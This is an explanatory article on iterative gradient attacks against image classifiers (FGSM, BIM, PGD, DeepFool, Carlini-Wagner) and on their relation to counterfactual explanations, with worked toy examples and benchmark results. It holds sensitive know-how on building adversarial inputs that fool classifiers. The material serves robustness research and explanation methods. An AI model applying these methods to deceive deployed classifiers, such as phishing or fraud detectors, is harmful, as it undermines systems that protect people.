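# Iterative Gradient Attacks on Classifiers and Their Use for Counterfactual Explanations

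## Classifiers, input gradients and the two kinds of altered input

An iterative gradient attack is a procedure for making a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. It starts from an input that the classifier gets right, such as a photograph, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's error, nudges the pixels to increase that error, and repeats. The result is an *adversarial example*, an input deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. It often looks the same as the original to a person.

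The same kind of search can also help explain a classifier's decision. When an automated system refuses someone a loan, that person may want to know what would have changed the outcome. The search can look for a slightly different application that the system would have accepted, which researchers call a *counterfactual explanation*. For loans, it can change the application's fields directly. For images, changing raw pixels tends to produce adversarial examples, so many researchers run the search on the compressed code of a generative model instead.

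Gradient attacks and counterfactual explanations both need a measure of the classifier's error, a way to calculate how changes to the input affect that error, and a measure of how far the altered input is from the original.

### From an input to a loss

A classifier is a function with a large number of adjustable weights, which training sets. Given an input, a neural-network classifier computes one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

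$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Exponentiating makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to one. The results depend only on the differences between scores. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) uses this fact to prevent overflow by subtracting the largest score from all of them before exponentiating in its code.

A toy case makes the later steps concrete. Take a grey image of three pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a classifier with two classes and the scores

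$$z_{\text{cat}} = 2x_1 - x_2 + x_3, \qquad z_{\text{dog}} = -x_1 + 3x_2.$$

For the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) the scores are 1.2 for cat and 0.7 for dog. Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, so the answer is "cat".

The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which the lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) give as $-\log p(y|x)$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class $y$. The other classes affect the loss only by changing that probability. The loss for the toy image is 0.47 if it shows a cat and 0.97 if it shows a dog. The loss falls to zero as the probability of the true class approaches one, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over many labelled examples.

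### The gradient with respect to the input

A training program adjusts each weight using the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Backpropagation calculates these rates with the chain rule. It starts at the loss and works backwards through the layers, multiplying by the local rate of change at each one.

An attacker holds the weights fixed and continues the backward pass to the pixels. This produces the *input gradient*, one number for each input value, giving the rate at which the loss changes with that value. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) omits the weights from its notation because only the image varies.

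For cross-entropy after a softmax, the derivative of the loss with respect to a class's score is that class's probability, minus one if the class is the true one. In the toy case, with "cat" as the true class, this is −0.38 for the cat score and +0.38 for the dog score. Multiplying these derivatives by the weights and summing over the two classes gives the input gradient (−1.13, 1.51, −0.38). Brightening the second pixel by 0.01 would therefore raise the loss by about 0.015, while brightening the first by the same amount would lower it by about 0.011. These rates hold only near the starting image because the probabilities change with the pixels, so iterative attacks recompute the gradient after every small step.

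One can also take the gradient of a class score instead of the loss. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, uses this gradient to draw "saliency maps", which show the pixels a class score is most sensitive to. Computing each map takes a single backward pass, and for colour images the map keeps the largest magnitude among a pixel's colour channels. A review, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), describes the pixels with large magnitudes as those that need to change least to affect the score most. This applies to tiny changes and doesn't establish what a larger, recognisable change to the picture would do.

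### Norms and the budget

Let $\delta$ be the difference between the altered image and the original. The maximum-change norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest absolute change to any single pixel. The Euclidean norm, $\|\delta\|_2$, is the straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose someone changes the toy image from (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.5). Each pixel changes by 0.1, so the maximum change is 0.1 and the Euclidean distance is 0.17. Changing only the second pixel, by 0.17, gives the same Euclidean distance but a larger maximum change. The *budget*, $\epsilon$, is the largest change an attack may make. A maximum-change budget of 0.1 allows the first alteration but not the second. The first alteration also changes the scores to 0.8 for cat and 1.1 for dog, so the classifier now labels the image "dog".

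Digital images usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers state budgets either on that scale or as fractions of 255. A budget of 16, or 16/255, is common. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, use it throughout a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks. Kurakin and colleagues made it the upper limit for most of their experiments because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if they perceive them at all. Whether a change counts as small depends on the data. For scans of handwritten digits, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, allowed a change of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. They reasoned that each pixel there means roughly "ink" or "no ink", and that people can still read the altered digits easily. The budget is a rough proxy for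 whether a person would still give the image the same label.

### Adversarial examples

Attacks of this general type are older than deep learning. In its taxonomy, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces them to 2004 work on getting messages past linear spam filters, with a theoretical forerunner in 1988. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Battista Biggio and colleagues found that using gradients to optimise an input fooled much more capable models. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples" and showed that deep networks for image classification were vulnerable to them.

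Goodfellow and colleagues highlight two of that group's findings. On some datasets, people could not tell the altered images from the originals. The same altered image also often fooled several networks, including ones with different architectures or training data.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed deep networks' vulnerability to small input changes to their linear behaviour, whereas many people had suspected their extreme nonlinearity. They started from a linear score like those in the toy classifier. If every input value changes by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight and $n$ is the number of input values. The effect on the score therefore grows with $n$, even though no input value changes by more than $\epsilon$.

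A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If every weight has magnitude 0.01, moving each value by one step out of 255 in the direction that raises the score shifts the score by about 5.9, enough to multiply the odds between two classes by more than 300. If the steps were in random directions, their effects would mostly cancel and the score would typically shift by about 0.015, which is why random noise is a much weaker attack than following the gradient.

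The argument shows that linearity in many dimensions is *sufficient* for adversarial examples, but later researchers disagreed about whether it is the main reason real networks have them. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, collects the rival accounts. In one, adversarial examples lie just outside the region of realistic data, near tilted decision boundaries. In another, they arise from patterns in the training data that do predict the label but that people do not use.

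An attacker's method depends on what they can see of the model. In a *white-box* setting, they have its parameters and gradients. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes the current convention, in which the attacker also knows the architecture, the loss function and any defence, but may only change the input, within the budget, and not the training data or the weights. In a *black-box* setting, the attacker has neither the parameters nor the gradients. Wang and colleagues divide black-box attacks by whether the attacker can see the model's scores, only its final label, or no output at all. In the last case, the attacker builds the example on a surrogate model and hopes that it also works on the target. NIST adds a grey area between the two settings, which includes, for instance, an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

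White-box access is a strong assumption, made mainly to test a system against the worst case, as NIST explains. Real attackers may not use gradients. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, made by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring.

Attacks also differ in their goal. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a particular answer chosen beforehand. The two goals are the same when there are only two classes, but they differ greatly on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection with many classes. Kurakin and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. They therefore also targeted the class the network considered least likely,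 which produces errors such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

### Counterfactual explanations

The second idea came from a debate about data-protection law. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted to tell people something useful about an automated decision without having to explain how a model with millions of parameters works. In their example, a person who was refused a loan learns that the reason was their annual income of £30,000, and that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

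A counterfactual explanation states that the system returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those values had been different. Many such statements are true of any decision. An income of a million pounds, for example, would presumably also have changed the score. Wachter and colleagues therefore ask for the statement that changes the values as little as possible, which they call the "closest possible world", a phrase from philosophy. They wanted the explanation to help the person affected understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change for next time.

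The method shows how the model's output depends on its inputs, without assuming anything about cause and effect in the world. It treats each input as if it could change without affecting the others. Wachter and colleagues defend this as a deliberate simplification, since an accurate causal model is hard to build and harder to explain to a lay person.

### One optimisation problem

Both searches look for an input that is near the original and gets a different output. Freiesleben writes them as a single problem, given here with a loss $\ell$ as the measure of how far the output is from the desired one:

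$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') + \lambda\, \ell\big(f(x'), y_{\text{des}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $f$ the classifier, $y_{\text{des}}$ the desired output and $d$ a distance, while $\lambda$ sets how much the output matters relative to the distance. Wachter and colleagues derive their version from the training objective by freezing the weights and letting the input vary. They solve it repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target. They also start from several random points, because a search can get stuck in a poor local solution. The different solutions can serve as alternative explanations. Attack papers often set a limit on the distance instead and maximize the loss on the true class within that limit.

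The choice of $d$ strongly affects which point is nearest. For each of three distances, the table gives the nearest point at which the toy classifier assigns "cat" and "dog" equal probability. The third, the Manhattan distance, is the sum of the sizes of the individual changes.

| Distance | Smallest value that reaches a tie | Altered image (from 0.5, 0.4, 0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum change | 0.0625 | (0.4375, 0.4625, 0.5375) |
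| Euclidean | 0.098 | (0.442, 0.477, 0.581) |
| Manhattan | 0.125 | (0.5, 0.525, 0.6) |

The Manhattan solution is much easier to put into words than the maximum-change solution because it changes only the most influential pixel, rather than every pixel equally. Wachter and colleagues chose the Manhattan distance for this reason when explaining a diabetes-risk model, and their explanations involved changes to only one or two measurements, such as insulin level.

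They found the same sensitivity in a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, entrance-exam score and earlier grade average. Keeping the network fixed, they searched for changes that would raise a below-average prediction to the average. With plain Euclidean distance, the search for one student set race, a variable coded 0 or 1, to −0.65. Once they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search raised the student's earlier grade average from 3.3 to 4.4 and barely changed the exam score. After they rescaled each variable by its spread in the data, the search left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score from 30.5 to 33.

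Freiesleben illustrates the two uses with a loan application. One altered version has a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan, which gives the applicant something to work towards. The only change in another is a false claim to own two more pets, which the bank is unlikely to check, and this tricks the system into approving the loan. Wachter and colleagues called adversarial perturbations counterfactuals "by a different name", but Freiesleben disputes that the two are the same.

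### Encoders, decoders and latent spaces

The formula lets $x'$ be any combination of pixel values, and almost all combinations look like static. Realistic images occupy a small part of the space, called the data manifold. A generative model trained on many examples can help a search stay near this manifold. Its *decoder* turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into an image, and the set of possible codes is the *latent space*. An *encoder* turns an image into a code. Because a decoder is usually a neural network, backpropagation can continue from the pixels through the decoder to the code, so a search can adjust the code instead of changing the pixels directly.

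Four families of generative model are relevant here. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) surveys the use of the first three.

- A variational autoencoder trains an encoder and a decoder together, so that codes drawn from a simple random distribution decode to plausible data.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which plays the part of the decoder, against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones.
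- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time, and makes a new image by starting from noise and repeating that step.
- A normalizing flow is a network that runs exactly in both directions, so that each image has one code and each code gives back one image.

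## Running the attack, from one gradient step to many

The simplest gradient attack works directly on the pixels. Suppose the attacker has white-box access and may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. They want the change $\delta$ that raises the classifier's loss $J$ on the true class $y$ the most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(x+\delta,\, y)$$

This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network because the loss is a complicated, nonlinear function of the pixels. Attacks differ mainly in how they approximate the solution.

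### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss with a straight-line approximation at the original image. With $g$ as the input gradient, this is

$$J(x+\delta,\, y) \approx J(x, y) + \sum_i g_i\, \delta_i$$

Each pixel now has its own term in the sum, so the attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ separately. If $g_i$ is positive, the best allowed change is $+\epsilon$, and if it is negative, the best is $-\epsilon$. This gives the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM):

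$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

The approximated loss rises by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and the whole attack costs one backward pass.

The three-pixel classifier from the previous section had the input gradient (−1.13, 1.51, −0.38) at the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6). With a budget of 0.1, FGSM lowers the first and third pixels and raises the second, giving (0.4, 0.5, 0.5), the change that turned "cat" into "dog". The third pixel moves as far as the second, although it has only a quarter of the effect, because a maximum-change budget limits each pixel separately.

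For a two-class classifier with linear scores, the approximation always gives the right direction, so FGSM finds the worst change within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this with a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. FGSM is no longer exact for a neural network, but at the same budget it made a maxout network (whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

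The sign function comes from the choice of budget. If the budget limits the Euclidean distance instead, the best step on the linearised loss is $\epsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$, which changes influential pixels more than others. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as "Fast Gradient L2". *Adversarial flows* (2024) treats the signed step as another normalised gradient step, with length measured by the maximum-change norm.

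Researchers disagree about how much taking the sign matters in practice. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) argues that doing so discards the gradient's magnitudes, which may contain useful information. It also acknowledges that signed steps remain the usual choice under a maximum-change budget, and cites experiments in which they clearly beat raw gradients for one-step attacks. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the choice between the two as unimportant in high dimensions. The toy classifier shows why the sign helps one-step attacks. A raw gradient step scaled to the same budget changes the pixels by (−0.075, 0.1, −0.025) and moves the gap between the two scores by 0.65, while the signed step moves it by 0.8. Over many steps, the pixels with small gradients can catch up, so the difference may well shrink.

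Taking the sign also keeps the step from shrinking when the classifier is very confident. The cross-entropy gradient is then tiny, so a raw gradient step would barely move the image.

### Many small steps: the basic iterative method

Since the gradient holds only near the starting image, Kurakin and colleagues split the single large step into many small ones and recomputed the gradient before each. In their *basic iterative method* (BIM), pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the update is

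$$X_0 = X, \qquad X_{N+1} = \text{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\Big\{ X_N + \alpha\, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X_N, y_{\text{true}})\big) \Big\}$$

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Start from a copy of the original image.
2. Run the current image through the classifier, compute the loss on the true class, and backpropagate to the pixels. The weights and the true class stay fixed throughout.
3. Keep only the sign of each value in the gradient.
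4. Add $\alpha$ to every pixel with a positive sign and subtract $\alpha$ from every pixel with a negative one.
5. Clip each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its *original* value, and to the valid range from 0 to 255.
6. Return to the second line, until the planned number of iterations is complete.

With a budget of 16, a pixel that began at 100 can end from 84 to 116. One that began at 250 can only end from 234 to 255, because 255 is the maximum pixel value. Clipping relative to the previous image instead of the original would let the changes build up past the budget.

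Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, the smallest change an ordinary digital image can store. They ran $\min(\epsilon + 4,\ 1.25\,\epsilon)$ iterations, which gives 5 at a budget of 4, 10 at a budget of 8 and 20 at a budget of 16. They chose this rule of thumb to let the image reach the edge of the budget without too much computation. At a budget of 16, a pixel needs 16 steps in one direction to reach the edge, so two of its 20 steps can go in the wrong direction and it will still get there.

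### A classifier on which the single step fails

A classifier with two inputs shows why it helps to recompute the gradient. Its margin, the amount by which the correct class is ahead, is

$$m = 0.5 - x_1 - 0.6\,x_2 + 2\,x_1 x_2$$

and it makes an error when $m$ is negative. The inputs can take any value. The attack starts at (0, 0), where $m$ is 0.5, with a budget of 1, so each input may end anywhere from −1 to 1. Any ordinary loss rises as the margin falls, so the attacker moves each input in whichever direction lowers $m$. The rates of change are

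$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_1} = -1 + 2x_2, \qquad \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_2} = -0.6 + 2x_1$$

At the start both rates are negative, so FGSM raises both inputs by the full budget, to (1, 1). The straight-line approximation predicts a margin of −1.1 there. The actual margin is 0.9, higher than before the attack, because the product term adds 2. That term does not affect the gradient at (0, 0), which is the only gradient FGSM uses.

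BIM with steps of 0.2 takes a different route:

| Step | Point reached | Margin | Rates of change there | Next move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 | −1, −0.6 | raise both |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.26 | −0.6, −0.2 | raise both |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.18 | −0.2, +0.2 | raise $x_1$, lower $x_2$ |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.02 | −0.6, +0.6 | raise $x_1$, lower $x_2$ |
| 4 | (0.8, 0) | −0.3 | −1, +1 | raise $x_1$, lower $x_2$ |
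| 5 | (1, −0.2) | −0.78 | −1.4, +1.4 | raise $x_1$, lower $x_2$ |
| 6 | (1, −0.4) | −1.06 | −1.8, +1.4 | raise $x_1$, lower $x_2$ |

The classifier first errs at step four. Clipping first takes effect at step six, when it brings $x_1$ back from 1.2 to 1. If the attack continues, it reaches (1, −1) at step nine, where the margin is −1.9, the lowest value anywhere in the budget.

At step two, BIM recomputes the gradient and starts lowering $x_2$, because raising $x_2$ reduces the margin only while $x_1$ is below 0.3, and $x_1$ has already reached 0.4. A single FGSM step of any length would fail to produce an error, because it raises both inputs together, and the margin never falls below 0.18 along that line.

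Real networks are also nonlinear along the attack direction. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear around an input. It found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions, and that there is significantly more nonlinearity in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation. That is a fair objection to the strict form of the explanation, but FGSM can succeed without exact linearity as long as enough of the gradient's signs stay correct along the way. The nonlinearity is a good reason to recompute the gradient during the attack.

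### Aiming for the least likely class

BIM is untargeted. Kurakin and colleagues' *least-likely-class method* is the targeted version. It first looks up the class to which the classifier gives the lowest probability on the original image, $y_{LL}$, and then lowers the loss on that class:

$$X_{N+1} = \text{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\Big\{ X_N - \alpha\, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X_N, y_{LL})\big) \Big\}$$

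This update uses the least likely class $y_{LL}$ as the label and subtracts the gradient term that BIM adds. Subtracting it lowers the loss for $y_{LL}$, which makes that class more probable. The step size, number of iterations and clipping are the same as in BIM. Replacing $y_{LL}$ with any other chosen class gives a general targeted attack.

### The comparison on 50,000 images

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues compared the three methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 network. They varied the budget from 2 to 128 and measured top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the network's first choice is correct) and top-5 accuracy (the share for which the correct class is among its first five choices).

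Even at the smallest budgets, FGSM halved top-1 accuracy and cut top-5 accuracy by about 40%. Accuracy then changed little until the budget reached about 32, and slowly fell to almost zero at 128. By that point the noise had made the images unrecognisable to people as well, so we can learn little about the network from its accuracy at the largest budgets. BIM made finer changes and did better than FGSM at budgets below 48, but larger budgets did not improve its results. The least-likely-class method made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

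They also reported accuracy on samples of 102 digital images, before printing and photographing them. Each setting used a different random sample. At a budget of 16, top-1 accuracy was 36.3% under FGSM, 28.4% under BIM and 1.0% under the least-likely-class method.

The method with the more demanding goal reduced accuracy the most, to 1.0%. An image assigned to the least likely class is also misclassified, so this result shows that almost every image in that sample could be misclassified within the budget. The samples differ, but the 28.4% accuracy under BIM probably reflects an incomplete search more than any robustness in the network.

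Newer results also show that the 2016 figures should not be taken as the limit of what BIM can do to an undefended network. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, another standard ImageNet network, with the same budget of 16 and ten steps of 1.6. BIM, which they call I-FGSM, made the network misclassify 99.6% of the attacked images, compared with 49.2% for FGSM. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2016 because the networks and images differ. Several of the newer attacks in the benchmark add momentum, a running average of past gradients, mainly to fool models other than the one supplying the gradients.

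### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wanted to train classifiers on the worst inputs within a budget, which meant finding those inputs reliably. They treated BIM as an instance of *projected gradient descent* (PGD), a standard method for optimising under a constraint. The name refers to descent on the negative loss, which is the same as climbing the loss:

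$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big( x^t + \alpha\, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^t, y)\big) \Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi$ replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. With a maximum-change budget, the projection clips each pixel, so the update is the same as BIM's.

Writing the attack this way makes it easy to change the norm. For a Euclidean budget, the step becomes $\alpha\, g/\|g\|_2$, and the projection multiplies the change $\delta$ by $\epsilon / \|\delta\|_2$ whenever its length exceeds $\epsilon$. With a budget of 1, for example, a change of (0.9, 0.8) has a Euclidean length of 1.20 and shrinks to (0.75, 0.66). A maximum-change budget of 1 would allow the original change, since neither component exceeds 1.

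Mądry and colleagues also began each run at a random point within the budget instead of at the original image. In the two-input classifier, the starting point affects which corner a run reaches. From (0, 0), steps of 0.2 lead to the corner (1, −1), where the margin is −1.9. From (−0.5, 0.2), the same steps produce an error on the third step and then lead to the opposite corner, (−1, 1), where the margin is −1.1. Both corners are local optima, so a run that reaches one stays there. With several random starts, the attacker can keep the best result. The change (−1, 1) points partly against the direction given by the gradient at (0, 0). Mądry and colleagues also found such changes in real networks, and the agreement with the original gradient got worse as the changes grew.

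To see how much the starting point mattered, Madry et al. ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of several images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The runs ended at many different points, roughly as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget, but with very similar losses. Madry et al. therefore conjectured that, for typical networks, no attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss than PGD does. They accepted that isolated points with much higher loss could exist where gradient methods rarely find them.

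The number of steps mattered for the networks trained to resist PGD. The MNIST network's accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. The CIFAR-10 network's was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. FGSM alone cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%.

Undefended networks also tend to fail quickly under iterative attacks. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255 and steps of a quarter of the budget. The median image took three iterations to be misclassified, so no pixel could have moved by more than three quarters of the budget.

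Step sizes and iteration counts vary a lot between studies. The last column of the table gives their product divided by the budget, which is how far a pixel could move, in multiples of the budget, if every step went in the same direction.

| Study and data | Budget | Step size | Iterations | Possible travel, in budgets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
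| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 76.5 (0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale) | 2.55 | 40 | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, training | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, hardest test | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| Wang and colleagues, ImageNet | 16 | 1.6 | 10 | 1 |
| Doldo and colleagues, ImageNet | 4 | 1 | up to 1,000 | 250 |

With a value of 1, a pixel that changes direction cannot still reach the edge. A random start can also place a pixel at the wrong edge, two budgets from the correct one, so with a value below 2 some pixels cannot get all the way across.

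More iterations do not always help, because steps of a fixed size can cycle between the same points. With a step size of 1, BIM on the two-input classifier jumps from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Both rates of change are positive at (1, 1), so the next step returns to (0, 0), and the attack alternates forever between these two points, both correctly classified. In image classifiers, Doldo and colleagues found cycles at the edge of the budget. Typically the gradient points towards a misclassified point just outside the budget, the step overshoots to one side, the projection brings the image back, and the next step overshoots to the other side.

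If an attack uses no momentum, and no randomness after the start, then returning to an earlier image traps it in a cycle, and further iterations are useless. Doldo and colleagues stopped each run at the first repeated image or as soon as the classifier made an error. Several popular software libraries did not check for such errors. On twelve robust networks, stopping early gave the same accuracy figures as running all 1,000 iterations. It saved about 90% or more of the iterations on eight networks but almost none on two, where cycles rarely formed. An attacker can use the saved iterations for new random starts.

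### Looking for the smallest change

FGSM, BIM and PGD have no reason to stay close to the original once they are inside the budget. On the two-input classifier, BIM continued to the corner long after the first error, although a maximum change of 0.41 would have been enough. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, contrast these fixed-budget attacks with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error:

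$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that the classifier's answer on } x+\delta \text{ differs from its answer on } x$$

This problem is more like a counterfactual search, but it is also harder to solve because the predicted label changes abruptly at the decision boundary and so has no useful gradient. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack deal with this in different ways.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, pretend at each step that the classifier is linear and jump to the nearest point on its approximate boundary. For a two-class classifier that decides by the sign of a function $f$, the step is

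$$r_i = -\frac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x_i), \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i$$

The gradient gives the direction of the shortest path to the approximate boundary, and the fraction makes the step exactly long enough to reach it. The algorithm takes steps until the predicted class changes, then enlarges the total change to the input by 2%, because the steps often end on the boundary rather than across it.

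With several classes, DeepFool computes the approximate distance to the boundary with every other class and steps towards the class whose boundary is nearest. If $f'$ is that class's score minus the original class's score, and $w'$ is the gradient of $f'$, the step is $|f'|\,w'/\|w'\|_2^2$. For the maximum-change norm it becomes $|f'|\operatorname{sign}(w')/\|w'\|_1$. On the linear three-pixel classifier, these formulas reach the Euclidean and maximum-change ties in the previous section's table in a single step.

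On the two-input classifier, DeepFool makes a larger change than necessary. From (0, 0), it first moves to (0.37, 0.22), where the margin is still 0.16, and then to (0.64, 0.15), where the margin is −0.04. The total change has Euclidean length 0.66, but the nearest point on the boundary, near (0.46, −0.12), is only 0.48 away. The first step raised $x_2$ based on the gradient at the starting point, and the attack ended before it could fully undo that increase. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the algorithm is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest change.

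In the DeepFool paper's own tests, DeepFool still found much smaller changes than FGSM. On GoogLeNet, an earlier ImageNet network, the Euclidean norm of the change averaged 0.19% of the image's norm for DeepFool and 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison disadvantaged FGSM, which is designed for a different norm and had to use one budget for every image, set high enough to fool the network on 90% of them. DeepFool also took about ten times as long, at 800 milliseconds per image compared with 80.

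Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the distance and the error into one objective, much as Wachter and colleagues later did for counterfactuals. Their Euclidean attack makes the classifier give a chosen class $t$ by minimising

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\, \max\Big( \max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa \Big)$$

where $Z$ stands for the scores before the softmax. The inner difference measures how far the target class is behind its strongest rival. Once the target is ahead by $\kappa$, the second term stops falling and only the distance is left to reduce. With $\kappa$ at zero the search settles close to the boundary, and a larger value gives a more confident error at the cost of a larger change.

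To keep pixel values between 0 and 1 without clipping, Carlini and Wagner write each pixel as $x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$ and search over $w$, which can be any number. They minimise the objective with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable, and start from several random points near the original. A binary search finds the smallest $c$ that still causes a misclassification. If $c$ is too small, the search never leaves the original image. If it is too large, the search moves quickly towards the target class but does little to keep the distance small. In their comparison of objectives, they ran up to 10,000 iterations for each of 20 values of $c$, whereas BIM uses 20 iterations in total at a budget of 16.

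Carlini and Wagner chose the score difference after comparing seven objectives on 1,000 attacks. For randomly chosen target classes on MNIST, attacks using the score difference always succeeded, with an average Euclidean change of 3.47. Attacks using cross-entropy also always succeeded, but with an average change of 4.35. Those using an objective based on the target's softmax probability succeeded only 55% of the time. The target's probability is almost flat around the original image and then rises steeply, so a $c$ large enough to start the search is far too large later on. Carlini and Wagner give the same explanation for cross-entropy, but it fits less well because the derivative of that loss with respect to the target's score is already close to −1 at the start, when the target's probability is near zero.

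When the changes are very small, rounding the optimised pixels to whole brightness levels can undo the attack. Carlini and Wagner repaired such cases by adjusting one pixel at a time, and counted an attack as successful only if the rounded image fooled the classifier.

Cinà and colleagues compared both families of attack with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. To find small changes with fixed-budget attacks, they ran each attack repeatedly, doubling or halving the budget until they had bracketed the smallest budget that worked, then narrowing the range. An attack scores 100% if, on every image, it matches the smallest change found by any of the attacks. For the maximum-change norm on CIFAR-10, the best implementation of BIM scored 94.6%, behind only two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adapts its step size. FGSM scored 62.9%, the Carlini and Wagner attack 62.5% and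 DeepFool 46.8%, all among the five worst.

Some of this reflects how the benchmark ran the attacks. DeepFool stopped after about 130 forward passes, while BIM used all the passes allowed, and the Carlini and Wagner attack normally takes far more iterations than the limit permits. Results also depended on the software. One library's BIM was among the five best attacks for the Euclidean norm on ImageNet, while another library's BIM scored 22.6% on CIFAR-10, the lowest of all. Nearly all the leading attacks normalised the gradient, so that the step size did not depend on how steep the loss was. None of the first-placed attacks used a fixed step size.

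## Checking that the attack is strong enough

An adversarial example is easy to verify by running the altered image through the classifier and checking that the answer is wrong and the change is within the budget. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the image may have no adversarial example within the budget or the search may have missed one. Accuracy under any particular attack is therefore only an upper bound on accuracy against the worst allowed change, and a better attack may reduce the measured accuracy.

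### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

*Robust accuracy* is the share of all test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the attack. Inputs that the model got wrong from the start count against it. *Attack success rate* is less settled, because researchers divide by different totals. Suppose a model misclassifies 10 of 100 images before any attack, and the attack then changes the answer on 54 of the other 90. Robust accuracy is 36%, but the success rate can be any of three figures:

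| Images counted as successes | Divided by | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 54 that the attack turned from right to wrong | The 90 that were right at first | 60% |
| The 54 that the attack turned from right to wrong | All 100 | 54% |
| All 64 that are wrong after the attack | All 100 | 64% |

Cinà and colleagues use the 64% version, so their success rate and robust accuracy always add to 100%. An attack that did nothing would still have a 10% success rate by that count.

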